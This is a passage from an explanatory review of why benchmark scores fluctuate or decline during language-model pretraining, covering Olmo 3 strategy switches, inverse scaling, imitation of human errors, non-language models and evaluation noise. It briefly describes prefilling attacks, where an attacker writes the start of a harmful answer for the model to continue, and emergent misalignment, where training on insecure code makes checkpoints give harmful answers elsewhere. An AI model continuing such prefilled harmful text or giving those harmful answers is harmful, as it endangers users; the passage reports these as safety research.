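Training with a high learning rate can make a network's weights bounce between the steep sides of a valley in the loss, so that the training loss oscillates from step to step. If this bouncing caused the collapses, a single update should often change the model's answers. Wen and colleagues restored the optimizer's saved state at an Olmo 3 32B checkpoint, trained for one step on randomly chosen documents, and measured the answers again. The answer probabilities barely changed, even with small batches and a learning rate of 0.01.

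They also averaged the weights of five consecutive checkpoints along the fluctuating curves. The averaged models had smaller swings on the Successive Answer test, but the swings didn't disappear.

The one-step test rules out bouncing between individual updates, but 2,500 updates separate the checkpoints around the arithmetic collapse, and small differences can grow over that many steps. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured this growth in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*. They made two copies of a checkpoint from a model with 77 million weights, with very slightly different weights (a nominal change of 0.00001), and continued training both on identical batches. After 200 steps, the copies' most probable next token differed in 35.7% of cases and their answers differed on 16.2% of benchmark questions, although their validation losses were almost the same.

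The size of the effect depended heavily on when the researchers made the change. In one comparison, the altered copy answered 28 of 200 questions differently from the other copy when the change came at step 2,000, and none differently when it came at step 4,000. After the step-2,000 change, both copies still scored exactly 56% because the gains and losses cancelled out.

Larger models seem to be less sensitive. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a version of OLMo that has about 1.5 billion weights, the copies predicted different next tokens only 2.3% of the time, and benchmark accuracy changed by less than 0.75 points on average. An effect this small is unlikely to explain an 81-point collapse in a model more than 20 times as large. But these were ordinary benchmarks, on which changes tend to cancel out, whereas the questions in the Successive Answer test all invite the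 same mistake, so changes could add up. A useful test would be to continue training Olmo 3 twice from the checkpoint at 2.17 trillion tokens, using the original data both times but slightly altering the weights in one run. If both copies collapsed at 2.19 trillion tokens, instability would be a poor explanation.

### Competition between strategies

Wen and colleagues propose that the model can use both strategies, and that the two compete for its limited capacity. Early in training, a model learns shallow patterns such as repeating an answer or continuing a sequence. Later it learns more general procedures, such as working out what the examples in the prompt have in common, but it keeps the shallow patterns. The text in each stretch of training may then strengthen one strategy and weaken the other. In-context learning and memorized labels compete in a similar way in small transformers, but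 the large models switch back and forth.

The best evidence for the role of the data comes from an experiment by Wen and colleagues. They continued pretraining an intermediate Olmo 3 32B checkpoint on three selections of its own pretraining text and tracked its score on the arithmetic test. With randomly chosen text, the model kept switching between continuing the sequence and doing the arithmetic. It settled on continuing the sequence when trained on text that, in the original run, had encouraged it to follow patterns, and on doing the arithmetic when trained on text that had encouraged the more general strategy.

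This suggests that the data can influence which strategy the model uses, although the researchers call the experiment preliminary. It covers one test and starts from one checkpoint. It also doesn't show which features of the text matter, or that the two strategies compete for capacity. The selected text might simply have taught the model more directly to follow sequences or ignore them.

The random order of the original data makes the explanation more puzzling. Between each pair of consecutive checkpoints around the collapse, the model trained on about 20 billion randomly drawn tokens, so the proportions of web pages, code and other broad types of text should hardly change from one interval to the next. If the data caused the collapse, the model must have been responding to small chance differences, perhaps in some rare kind of document. The one-step test suggests that a single batch isn't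 enough to cause the collapse, so the effect would have to build up over many batches.

Evidence about model size is also mixed. The larger models chose the general strategy more often after the same number of tokens, which fits the idea that extra capacity reduces competition. But larger models also use more computing power per token. When Wen and colleagues compared models at equal total computing power, the larger ones had no advantage, so it is hard to attribute the difference to capacity alone.

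In mode-hopping, the model seems to change strategy for particular kinds of prompt rather than for all prompts at once, so a checkpoint that fails one test may do well on another. Across Olmo 3 checkpoints, the correlation between flipped-label scores on two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, was only 0.43, and the correlation between sentiment and topic classification was close to zero. Scores on paraphrased versions of the same reviews were much more strongly correlated. Correlations between datasets were generally higher in the larger models.

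Wen and colleagues also looked for internal signs of which strategy a checkpoint would use. They tested several measures of the complexity of the model's activations and gradients, on the common assumption that simpler solutions generalize better. With the best layer chosen for each measure, the average correlations with accuracy ranged from 0.35 to 0.56. Random numbers gave about 0.4 under the same procedure, so the measures were little use as a general warning of collapse.

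Some evidence suggests that a model's internal knowledge can improve even while its answers fluctuate. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) describes experiments with probes, simple classifiers that predict a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's internal activations. In both sizes of Olmo 3, the error of a truth probe fell as pretraining went on, while the Truthy Answer score moved up and down. The two measurements use different statements, but together they suggest that a model's Truthy Answer score can fall while the model still represents the difference between truth and falsehood.

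The study infers the strategies entirely from the models' answers. In an earlier version, a May 2026 blog post, Wen and colleagues described the modes as separate algorithms implemented by separate circuits, and stated that recent data determines which circuits dominate. The later paper's abstract says only that the data may determine this, but its introduction keeps the stronger claim. To confirm the account, researchers would need to identify the parts of the network responsible for each strategy and follow them through a collapse, as Singh and colleagues did in their two-layer network.

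### Choosing a checkpoint for further training

Wen and colleagues examined whether their tests predict how well a checkpoint performs after further training. They compared two checkpoints of Olmo 3 32B, one at 4.5 trillion tokens that did well on the tests and one at 4.9 trillion that did badly.

They fine-tuned both checkpoints on worked solutions to mathematics problems and then tested them on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% and the later one 29.8%. They also trained both on 49,000 general examples and 1,000 examples of safe behavior, and measured their resistance to prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the beginning of a harmful answer for the model to continue. The earlier checkpoint scored 53% and the later one 21%.

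The researchers also tested more checkpoints around these two, and the final checkpoints of pretraining and of the next stage of training. The checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens still generalized best. Further pretraining improved performance on problems like those in the fine-tuning data, but not on GPQA, and it didn't increase resistance to attacks.

The GPQA difference is fairly uncertain. If each model answers each question once, a gap of 6.5 points is 2.1 standard errors on the main version of the test (448 questions) or 1.4 on its hardest subset (198 questions). The difference in resistance to attacks is much larger. The later checkpoint may also have done worse because longer training had made it more sensitive to fine-tuning, in which case its results on the six tests would be a coincidence. A stronger study would choose many high-scoring and low-scoring checkpoints from the same part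 of the run and check whether the high-scoring ones usually did better after the same fine-tuning.

Success on two other fine-tuning tasks in the study also rose and fell across pretraining checkpoints. In one, the researchers trained models on the inputs and outputs of a Python function with a meaningless name, then asked what the function did. In the other, they trained models on the distances between an unnamed city and other places, then asked which city it was.

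A third experiment concerned emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code also starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. The same training made some checkpoints more likely to choose harmful answers and others slightly less likely. A safety test on one checkpoint may therefore be a poor predictor of how neighbouring checkpoints behave.

### Slow declines in Pythia

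Researchers had found tasks on which scores declined over much of pretraining before they reported these rapid switches. That work grew out of research on inverse scaling, in which larger models tend to do worse on certain tasks. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a public contest to find such tasks and its eleven winning entries.

Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, asked whether a single model also got worse at these tasks as it trained. They tested Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same 300 billion tokens, in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion weights. They tested each size at seven checkpoints between 4 billion and 256 billion tokens, roughly doubling the number of tokens each time, and again when training was finished. They used ten multiple-choice tasks from the contest and two versions of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer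 with a popular misconception.

Scores clearly declined on both versions of TruthfulQA and on three other tasks:

- Memo Trap asks for a quotation with an unusual ending. If the model has to end "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy", it tends to write "fonder" instead.
- Pattern Match Suppression asks for a sequence such as A, B, A, B, A to end unexpectedly, but the model continues the alternation.
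- Hindsight Neglect asks whether a bet was a good decision. In the solved examples, every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. In the final question the outcome is misleading, and the model judges the bet by its outcome instead of its odds.

On all five tests, larger models tended to decline faster. On Resisting Correction, which asks the model to repeat a sentence without fixing its mistakes, performance generally improved with training, but the model with 12 billion weights got worse after being among the best. The largest model may also have declined on two other tasks. The remaining four tasks showed no clear pattern.

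Michaelov and Bergen chose tasks already known to cause trouble for larger models, so the results don't show how common such declines are. Their statistical analysis probably makes the results look more certain than they are, because it treats the 64 scores for each task as separate observations although they come from only eight training runs. The checkpoints are also too far apart to reveal a brief collapse, with no measurement between 128 and 256 billion tokens.

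The contest organisers found similar declines in a separate family of Anthropic models, which they followed through 15 checkpoints up to 400 billion tokens. *Inverse Scaling* reports that scores on Hindsight Neglect and Pattern Match Suppression fell during training at every model size. Scores on two other tasks fell only in the larger models. On several more, including Memo Trap, the larger models first improved and then declined.

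Some scores in these runs moved more like those in Olmo 3. Modus Tollens tests whether a model accepts a valid logical argument, and the correct answer to every question is "Yes". At each model size, the score switched direction several times during training. The organisers suggest that small changes in the model's preference for "Yes" or "No" could have caused this, because they affect every question at once. One of the contest tasks, Repetitive Algebra, also closely resembles the Repetitive Answer test.

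Scores sometimes recovered in larger models. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested Google's PaLM models, with up to 540 billion weights, and found that only four of the eleven contest tasks still showed inverse scaling. They attribute the recoveries to the largest models no longer mistaking an easier "distractor task" for the real one.

The question "A beagle is not a type of what?", with the options "dog" and "pigeon", illustrates the idea. A weak model guesses, a stronger one associates beagles with dogs and answers "dog", and a still stronger one takes the word "not" into account and answers "pigeon". Performance falls at the second stage even though the model has learned a useful association. These results compare finished models of different sizes, so they don't show that a single model would recover if it trained for longer. On some tasks,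 the largest PaLM model partially recovered but still performed worse than the smallest.

### When better prediction means repeating human mistakes

The decline on TruthfulQA has another plausible cause, which would persist even if the model had unlimited capacity. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people write, and people often write false things. As the model gets better at predicting their text, it may become more likely to repeat their mistakes.

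One TruthfulQA question is about what to take for a viral infection. The correct answer is rest and fluids, and one of the wrong answers is antibiotics, which don't work against viruses. Suppose that 60% of the people who answer this question online recommend antibiotics and 40% recommend rest. For simplicity, suppose also that these are the model's only two options.

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
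|---|---|---|
| Probability of "rest" | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Probability of "antibiotics" | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Average loss on what people write | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Answer under likelihood scoring | Correct | Wrong |

The later checkpoint matches the text exactly and has the lowest possible loss, but it gets the question wrong. In the earlier example about Earth's core, further training could still correct the answer by raising the probability of "iron" above that of "magma". Here the wrong answer is the best prediction, so training on more text of the same kind will not correct it.

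The same reasoning applies to other human errors, such as the programming mistakes that *Inverse Scaling* discusses. Code that already contains a mistake is more likely to continue with further mistakes, so a model that predicts code well will imitate this pattern. Larger code models wrote correct programs more often overall, but the gap between their results on correct and flawed starting code widened.

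The best prediction can depend on context. Medical textbooks rarely recommend antibiotics for a virus, so a model that recognises textbook-like questions can answer correctly and still predict human text well. Larger models can therefore improve on truthfulness tests without any change in the training objective. Post-training can also help, because developers can reward correct answers instead of common ones.

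Imitation is a reasonable explanation for the Pythia results, but the correct answers in TruthfulQA might also have become less probable for other reasons, such as their wording. Researchers could test the imitation explanation by pretraining otherwise identical models on text with different proportions of a particular misconception and checking whether the decline is steeper when the misconception is more common.

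### Declines that seldom reverse

Developers have to decide how to respond to a falling score while the model is still training. *Bielik 11B v3* describes tracking the model's average score on one collection of Polish benchmarks and one of English benchmarks. A large fall in either language was an early sign of wider problems with the model. The paper attributes most declines to the data and reports that they seldom reversed. Olmo 3's arithmetic score, by contrast, recovered completely within 20 billion tokens.

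The averages probably explain much of the difference. If a score on one of 20 equally weighted tasks dropped from 81% to 0%, the average would fall by only about 4 points, and a rise on another task could hide even that. An average that keeps falling means that several tasks are getting worse together, or that one is getting much worse and not recovering. Either is more likely to reflect a lasting change in the model than a temporary switch of strategy on one kind of prompt. Wen and colleagues also found that scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable, so Bielik's monitoring method would probably have missed the collapse in Olmo 3.

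The data also differed. Olmo 3 kept receiving random samples from the same mixture, so whatever pushed the model towards the wrong strategy could soon be followed by text that pushed it back. A fault in a dataset, such as badly extracted pages or too little text in one language, can affect every batch until someone corrects it, so there is no particular reason to expect the model to recover until then.

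Bielik's developers also started from an existing model, Mistral 7B. They duplicated some of its layers to reach 11 billion weights and continued pretraining on 1.1 trillion tokens. About 54% of the documents were Polish and 20% English. The model could therefore lose abilities it had learned from the original training data, and it would regain them only if it could also learn them from the new data. The low learning rate, which peaked at 0.000025, may have slowed any recovery.

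Finally, the developers' response could make declines look more permanent than they are. They used the benchmarks to catch problems quickly, without waiting for a full pass through the data. If they changed the data or went back to an earlier checkpoint whenever scores fell, they would seldom have found out whether the model could recover on its own. The report's observation is useful advice for developers, but the report doesn't count declines and recoveries, so there is no recovery rate to compare with Olmo 3.

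Results from a much smaller model show that the choice of benchmarks also matters. In *Raising Bars, Not Parameters*, Fatimah, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) tested the first version of LilMoo, a Hindi model with 670 million weights, on ten Hindi benchmarks every 10 billion training tokens. Its training loss fell without major spikes, and its scores on ARC, HellaSwag and CSQA (a test of filling in a missing name or term) rose steadily. But its scores on MMLU, TruthfulQA, COPA (a test of cause and effect) and IITP-MR (a set of film reviews) were erratic.

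Scores on MMLU and TruthfulQA probably fell because the model never learned enough to do either task. It didn't score 5 points above guessing on either benchmark at any checkpoint, so a fall there can't represent the loss of much ability. This explanation works less well for the film reviews, where the model was already more than 5 points above guessing at the first checkpoint and then tended to get worse. The film review score was also among the most volatile, so it is unclear whether the decline was real.

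Fatimah and colleagues used only benchmarks that reliably tracked the model's progress for their main comparisons. This is sensible for comparing training methods on a small budget, but a benchmark chosen because its scores rise steadily is unlikely to reveal a sustained decline. A developer who watched only such benchmarks could miss the kind of problem the Bielik team was looking for.

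## Chemistry, cell biology and human reading times

A task score can get worse while validation loss improves because the score measures something other than next-token prediction, or because the test data differ from the training data. These causes are easy to confuse. The translation experiment involved both, since BLEU doesn't measure next-token prediction and the scores fell only when the pretraining text contained no French.

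Measuring loss on the test's own data helps separate the possible causes. If that loss rises while loss on the training distribution falls, the form of the score can't be responsible, because both measures are losses. If it keeps falling while the score gets worse, the model is still improving at predicting the test data, and the more likely cause is that predicting the data well differs from what the score measures. Researchers have made such comparisons in cell biology, chemistry and psycholinguistics.

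| Test | Loss on the test's own data | Score of another form |
|---|---|---|
| Cells from an outside benchmark | Falls, then rises | Not measured |
| New cells of types seen in training | Falls | Improves |
| Properties of molecules | Falls | Levels off, fluctuates or gets worse |
| Human reading times | Falls | Improves, then usually gets worse |

A falling loss in this comparison doesn't prove that the training data suit the task. In the translation experiment, loss on the French references kept falling even though the French missing from the training data seemed to matter.

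### Single cells: two losses that diverge

The model in *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* learns from measurements of gene activity in individual cells. A separate network compresses the activity of 18,080 genes in each cell into eight tokens, and a transformer learns to predict these tokens in sequences of 32 cells of the same type. The training data came from about 200 million human cells in scBaseCount, an Arc Institute collection covering many tissues and studies.

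During each run, the researchers also measured the loss on cells from a benchmark for predicting how cells respond to perturbations, such as switching off a gene. They used only the control cells, in which no gene had been targeted. As mentioned earlier, this loss fell and then rose past its starting value while loss on held-out scBaseCount cells kept falling. The early fall lasted only a few hundred steps. The loss followed this pattern at all five model sizes, from 1.3 to 84 million weights, and with every amount of training data.

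The paper doesn't name the benchmark, and it plots the rise without giving a number. The rise could be large. Guessing evenly among the 256 possible codes would give a loss of about 5.5 nats. If the first measurement came before any training, the finished models predicted the control cells worse than even guessing would.

Both losses use the same formula and tokenizer, so the form of the measure can't explain the divergence. The tokenizer was trained on scBaseCount, which may have made the control cells harder to predict, but it stayed fixed during the run and so can't explain why the loss changed direction. Memorization is also unlikely, since training and validation loss ended at 3.10 and 3.09 in a representative run. Another run did overfit because it sampled every cell type equally often, which repeated the few cells of rare types many times. In that run, the scBaseCount validation loss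 itself turned upward, from about 3.54 to 3.61.

The researchers attribute the rise to the shift towards the bulk of the training data. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. One test would be to add some of the benchmark's control cells to the training data and see whether the rise disappears. It is also unclear whether the model became worse at generating such cells, since a few very bad predictions can dominate the average loss.

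The study also includes nearly the reverse comparison, with matching data but a different form of score. Ten checkpoints of a model with 4.4 million weights each generated new cells of 131 types, and the researchers compared the average gene activity of these cells with that of real held-out cells. As validation loss fell from 3.61 to 3.09, the correlation between the two activity profiles rose from 0.947 to 0.960. A second sample of real cells, passed through the same tokenizer, reached 0.964. Across checkpoints, the correlation between this score and the loss was −0.99.

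A score can therefore follow loss very closely when the data match, even if its form differs from that of the loss. But this score compares only averages, so it could miss other faults, such as too little variety among the generated cells.

### Molecules: better prediction, mixed results

Sagawa and Kojima (2026), in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, trained models on molecules written in SMILES, a notation that represents a chemical structure as a line of text (ethanol is CCO). The models learned to fill in hidden symbols instead of predicting the next one. They had 60,000 to 204 million weights, excluding symbol embeddings, and trained on 0.7 to 42.4 billion tokens. Loss on held-out molecules fell with larger models, more data and longer training.

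The researchers tested the models on 36 tasks from MoleculeNet, a widely used set of benchmarks for predicting molecular properties. Seven are classification tasks, such as predicting whether a molecule is toxic. Five involve predicting a measured quantity, such as solubility in water, and 24 involve predicting quantities from quantum chemistry. For each task, they either fine-tuned the whole model or froze it and trained only a linear probe on its internal representations. They averaged the results over three random seeds.

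They then calculated the rank correlation between pretraining loss and error on each task. The table counts the negative correlations, which mean that models with lower loss tended to do worse on the task.

| What varied | Models or checkpoints compared | Negative after fine-tuning | Negative with a linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 7 | 0 of 36 | 4 of 36 |
| Amount of data | 5 | 9 of 36 | 5 of 36 |
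| Training time within one run | 17 | 26 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

(The paper's text gives 26 as the count for the linear probe, but its list of correlations shows that this is the count for fine-tuning.)

Lower loss was a fairly good guide to performance when it came from using a larger model, but a poor guide to which checkpoint of a single run to use. On the solubility task, the error after fine-tuning fell from 1.61 for the smallest model to 0.54 for the largest. In the single run examined, a model with 4.9 million weights passed through the largest dataset four times. Its average performance after fine-tuning levelled off early, while its performance with a linear probe tended to get worse.

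The problem may be less widespread than the count of 26 suggests. Rank correlations ignore the size of a change, so a long but slight decline can produce a strongly negative value. The tasks also overlap. Four concern closely related energies of the same molecules, and all four have a correlation of −0.47 after fine-tuning. Another twelve cover four quantities, each calculated by three methods.

Unfamiliar molecules don't seem to be the main problem, because the loss on the test molecules also kept falling. That loss measures only how well the model fills in hidden symbols. A molecule's toxicity isn't written in its SMILES string, so pretraining helps the model predict toxicity only if the features it uses to fill in symbols are also useful for predicting toxicity. This is probably why the results varied so much between tasks, though the study doesn't identify the features involved.

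The experiment also makes two other explanations less likely. Average performance peaked before the end of the first pass through the data, so repeated molecules can't have stopped the improvement. The learning rate stayed constant after a short warm-up, so the cause here can't be the falling learning rate that Rofin and colleagues blame for overtraining in language models.

### Curvature and gradients as alternatives to loss

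Sagawa and Kojima looked for a better indicator than loss and tried the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature of the loss over all directions in which the weights can change. A low value indicates flatness, which earlier language experiments had linked to better results on later tasks. Calculating the trace exactly would be impractical, so they estimated it from random directions, using 50,000 molecules per checkpoint.

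The trace fell almost steadily during pretraining, like the loss, while task performance levelled off or fluctuated. It gives only one number per checkpoint, so it can't predict that one task will improve while another gets worse. If the weights were becoming more sensitive to change, as in the overtraining experiments, one would expect curvature to rise, but overall it fell. Fine-tuning could still have moved the weights in the few directions where curvature rose.

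They also tried a measure that depends on the task. It compares g_p, the average gradient of the pretraining loss, with g_t, the average gradient of the task's loss:

distance = |g_t − g_p| / (|g_t| · |g_p|)

A small distance is supposed to mean that pretraining and the task move the weights in similar directions. In practice, the distance changed in a similar way for every task and correlated only weakly with performance. One weakness of the formula is that doubling both gradients halves the distance, so the measure depends on their size as well as their direction. The researchers point to a different problem. Fine-tuned models stayed close to the checkpoint they started from and ended in different places for different tasks, so the direction of pretraining gave little information about where a good solution lay.

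Simple properties of the datasets, such as molecule length or class balance, didn't explain the differences between tasks either. Sagawa and Kojima therefore recommend testing candidate checkpoints, model sizes and amounts of data on a small validation set from the target task. This requires labelled examples before pretraining is finished, but it measures performance on that task directly.

### Reading times: prediction that becomes less human

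Psycholinguists use language models to study how people read. A word's surprisal is the model's loss on that word, given here in bits, so a word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. For words with several tokens, researchers add the tokens' surprisals. People tend to spend longer on words with high surprisal, so researchers can test how closely a model's predictions resemble readers' expectations.

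Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, tested eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. They used two sets of reading times. In one, 181 people read stories and pressed a button to reveal each word. In the other, an eye tracker recorded 10 people reading newspaper editorials.

For each checkpoint, they fitted one regression that predicted reading times from basic information such as a word's length and position, and another that also included surprisal. The measure of fit is the resulting gain in log-likelihood:

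ΔLL = ln P(reading times | basics and surprisal) − ln P(reading times | basics)

The gain measures how much a model's surprisal improves the prediction of reading times. For most models, it peaked after 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, and then declined, while perplexity on the same stories and editorials kept improving. Model size made no systematic difference to the fit at the peak, but after 300 billion tokens, larger models fit reading times worse.

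The models were getting better at predicting the texts that people had read, so this decline doesn't mean that they were losing an ability. Their predictions became less like those of human readers because they became more accurate than people's. On TruthfulQA, by contrast, better prediction may lead a model to repeat the mistakes of human writers.

### Rare words

Oh and Schuler suggested that the models had become "superhuman" at predicting some words, probably nouns and adjectives in particular. Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, tested this idea on four sets of English reading times, dividing the words into five groups by frequency. Models that predicted words better tended to fit reading times worse, and this tendency was strongest among the rarest words.

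Suppose, for example, that each bit of surprisal adds 4 milliseconds to the predicted reading time. An early checkpoint gives a rare word a probability of 1/1,024, or 10 bits, so the regression predicts a delay of 40 milliseconds. A later checkpoint gives the word a probability of 1/16, or 4 bits, and the predicted delay drops to 16 milliseconds. If people still take an extra 40 milliseconds, the later checkpoint predicts the word better, but the reading-time prediction is worse. The regression could compensate by assigning more time to each bit, but it would then overestimate the time people spend on common words.

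The Pythia checkpoints followed this pattern. Up to step 256, the models mainly learned to predict common words. They then learned rarer words, which improved the fit to reading times until about step 1,000. After that, the errors in predicting reading times for rare words began to grow, and they grew faster in larger models. The larger models also relied more on distant context to predict rare words, which may be one way they differ from readers with limited memory.

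*The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) reports that the effect isn't caused by models having seen the reading passages during training, because it persists in models trained on filtered text. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) finds a similar effect of model size in brain scans as well as reading speed.

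### Does reading follow simpler statistics?

Michaelov and Levy (2026) propose a more general explanation in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*. Readers usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, which may be too little time to combine it fully with everything before it. Their eye movements may therefore depend on simple statistics, such as how often a word follows the one or two words before it. Pythia's predictions resemble these statistics most closely at around step 1,000, which is also when they fit reading times best.

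Across checkpoints from three model families, the models that most resembled these simple statistics also had the surprisals most strongly correlated with reading times. This supports the proposal, but two quantities that both rise and then fall during training will be correlated even if neither affects the other. The researchers also counted word sequences in collections of up to trillions of tokens. Statistics based on single words and pairs predicted reading times no worse when computed from more text, which is harder to explain if more data by itself makes the predictions worse.

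In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that the decline depends on what people are reading. They trained five Chinese models with 14 million to 1.4 billion weights on 30 billion tokens, and compared 40 checkpoints of each with eye-tracking data from three collections of text. The table shows the results for the largest model over three measures of reading time.

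| Reading material | Step with the best fit (of 750,000) | Loss of fit by the end |
|---|---|---|
| GECO-CN, a detective novel | 330,000 to 450,000 | 1–3% |
| HKP, news reports | 4,096 to 60,000 | 24–41% |
| MECO, encyclopedia-style passages | 4,096 | 76–85% |

All three rows describe the same checkpoints, so later training didn't make this model a worse match for Chinese readers in general. The explanation based on simple statistics is also incomplete, because the model's resemblance to three-word statistics fell by the same amount on the novel as on the news reports, but its fit to reading times declined substantially only on the news.

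Zhu and colleagues consider genre a possible cause but can't isolate it, because they had only one work of fiction. Genre alone is unlikely to explain the result. The novel is by Agatha Christie, and Oh and colleagues found that larger models were a worse fit for English readers of the same book, among other readers. The encyclopedia result is also less secure than the others because it comes from only 12 passages.

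### Human-like predictions inside larger models

A different challenge concerns which layer of the model is used to calculate surprisal. A transformer processes text through a series of layers, and researchers normally use the last one. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) also calculated surprisal from earlier layers, by applying the model's final output step directly to those layers' activations. They tested 21 models with up to 66 billion weights.

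Earlier layers often fit reading times much better. On the newspaper editorials, for example, the average gain from surprisal was about 70% higher in the second fifth of the layers than in the last fifth. With the best layer chosen for each model, larger models generally fit human data at least as well as smaller ones. Choosing the best layer afterwards favors models with more layers, but the result didn't depend on a few layers that happened to fit well. In many of the larger models, most of the inner layers beat the best last-layer result in their model family.

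There were exceptions. On a task in which people choose between two possible next words, larger models still fit worse on one set of stories, and results across 13 languages were mixed. The best layer also depended on the measure. Early layers fit quick eye movements best, while later layers tended to fit slower responses such as the N400. The N400 is an electrical brain signal that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. This difference between layers may help explain Michaelov and Levy's observation that stronger models predict reading times worse but predict some other measures of language processing better.

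Kuribayashi and colleagues tested finished models, so they don't show whether the decline during training would disappear too. Repeating the comparison on Pythia's checkpoints would test this. If the best inner layer still fit human reading times equally well after step 1,000, training would have changed the model's final predictions without removing the more human-like predictions from its inner layers.

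## How much of the fluctuation is noise

Many falls in a benchmark score happen by chance. Suppose a model's accuracy on 1,000 questions drops from 50% to 48% between two checkpoints. The chance element could lie in any of four places:

- The questions: another 1,000 questions of the same kind would give both checkpoints slightly different scores.
- The answers: if the evaluator samples the model's answers at random, a second attempt at the same questions gives a different score.
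- The weights: every update moves them, and a checkpoint saved a few hundred steps later might have scored higher.
- The run: with a different random seed, the model might not have dipped at that point.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the first two with a standard identity:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

For example, suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering half the questions correctly and a 20% chance on the other half. Its expected accuracy is 50%, and the variance per question is 0.25. Of this, 0.09 comes from differences between questions and 0.16 from randomness in the answers. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is √(0.25/1000), or about 1.6 points. Averaging 16 sampled answers per question would reduce it to 1.0 point. More sampling could not reduce it below about 0.95 points, because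 the remaining variance depends on which questions are in the test.

Noise from the choice of questions matters if the claim is that the model got worse at arithmetic, but not if the claim is only that it got worse at these 1,000 questions. Wang points out that a plot of scores during training hides this part of the noise, because every checkpoint answers the same questions. The curve can be smooth even if the questions happen to favor one checkpoint over another.

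### A drop of two points

The two checkpoints answered the same questions, which allows a more sensitive comparison than if they had answered different sets. With different sets, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be 1.6 × √2, or 2.2 points, and a drop of 2 points would be unremarkable.

Suppose that 60 answers went from right to wrong and 40 from wrong to right. The other 900 questions had the same result both times. With b = 60, c = 40 and N = 1,000, the paired standard error is

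SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N

which is 1.0 point. The drop is now twice its standard error. If each of the 100 changes had been equally likely to go either way, 60 or more would have gone from right to wrong only 2.8% of the time.

On small benchmarks, score differences must be much larger to be statistically significant. HumanEval has 164 problems, and Wang calculates that two models scoring around 50% must differ by 11 points to be significant at the usual 5% level in an unpaired test. A paired test reduces this to 8 points, and averaging over many sampled answers as well reduces it to between 2 and 4.

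Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that the paired standard error was usually close to the ordinary standard error of one model's score. For 1,000 questions at 50% accuracy, that means about 250 questions that only one of the two models answers correctly. The example above assumes that neighbouring checkpoints differ on fewer questions than this, so a developer should check that assumption by counting the changed answers.

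The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. A model tends to get paraphrases of one question, or several questions about one passage, right or wrong together. If 1,000 questions came in 100 groups of 10, and the model always got each group all right or all wrong, the test would be only as informative as 100 independent questions, and the true standard error would be about three times as large. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for such clustered data. *evalci* (2026) reports that the correction can more than triple the usual standard error. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that the standard errors in typical evaluations were 40 to 60% too small. If the true standard error in the example were 2 points instead of 1, the drop would be no larger than its standard error.

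### Looking at many checkpoints

Developers rarely make only one comparison, and the 2.8% chance applies to each one. A run with 40 checkpoints has 39 pairs of neighbours. If the model's ability stayed constant, one would expect about one drop of this size (39 × 0.028 = 1.1), and the chance of at least one would be about two in three. A developer who followed ten such benchmarks would expect about eleven drops. Real progress makes these drops rarer, but late in training the progress between neighbouring checkpoints is often small.

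Comparing the latest score with the best so far is even more misleading. A standard error of 1.0 for the difference implies a standard deviation of about 0.7 for each checkpoint's score. The best of 40 such scores will be about 1.5 points above the model's true level by luck alone, so the next checkpoint will probably look like a decline.

Averaging can also reveal a real difference that single checkpoints obscure. Wang compared two training runs from the same starting checkpoint on 500 software-repair problems from SWE-bench Verified. One run appeared better throughout, but with one answer per problem, the difference was only 1.7 standard errors. When Wang averaged each problem's results over five consecutive checkpoints, the difference rose to 3.5 standard errors.

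### Answers that keep flipping

Nishida and colleagues show how large the fluctuations can be. They followed seven models, with 150 million to 13 billion weights, through about 2.1 trillion tokens of pretraining. For most of each run, they had a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, or about every 4 billion tokens for the larger models.

Multiple-choice questions, exams, arithmetic and judging whether one sentence follows from another were all scored by exact match. Over the last fifth of the 13-billion-parameter model's checkpoints, the standard deviation of the score was 2.9 points for multiple choice and 2.1 for exams, but only 0.5 for arithmetic.

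Exact match can't be the only cause, because scores also fluctuated on question answering and reading comprehension, where the researchers gave partial credit according to how many characters an answer shared with the reference. The standard deviations for those tasks were 1.2 and 1.7 points. The researchers also used a graded measure, COMET, for translation, the only task with a smooth curve.

The overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points. If the eight fluctuating categories had varied independently, a plain average of them would have had a standard deviation of about 0.7. This suggests that most of the movement from one checkpoint to the next was specific to each kind of task, rather than the model getting better or worse at everything at once.

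Nishida and colleagues measured the average change in each question's score between consecutive checkpoints, and how much the text of the answers changed. Neither measure fell consistently as model size increased.

They tried two remedies, each using the most recent 2, 3, 5, 10 or 20 checkpoints. Checkpoint averaging takes the mean of the weights and tests the resulting model. A checkpoint ensemble takes a majority vote of the checkpoints' answers to each question, which requires evaluating each checkpoint and works only when there is a short list of possible answers. Both made the scores steadier. Averaging helped the mean score more, while voting was better at steadying individual answers.

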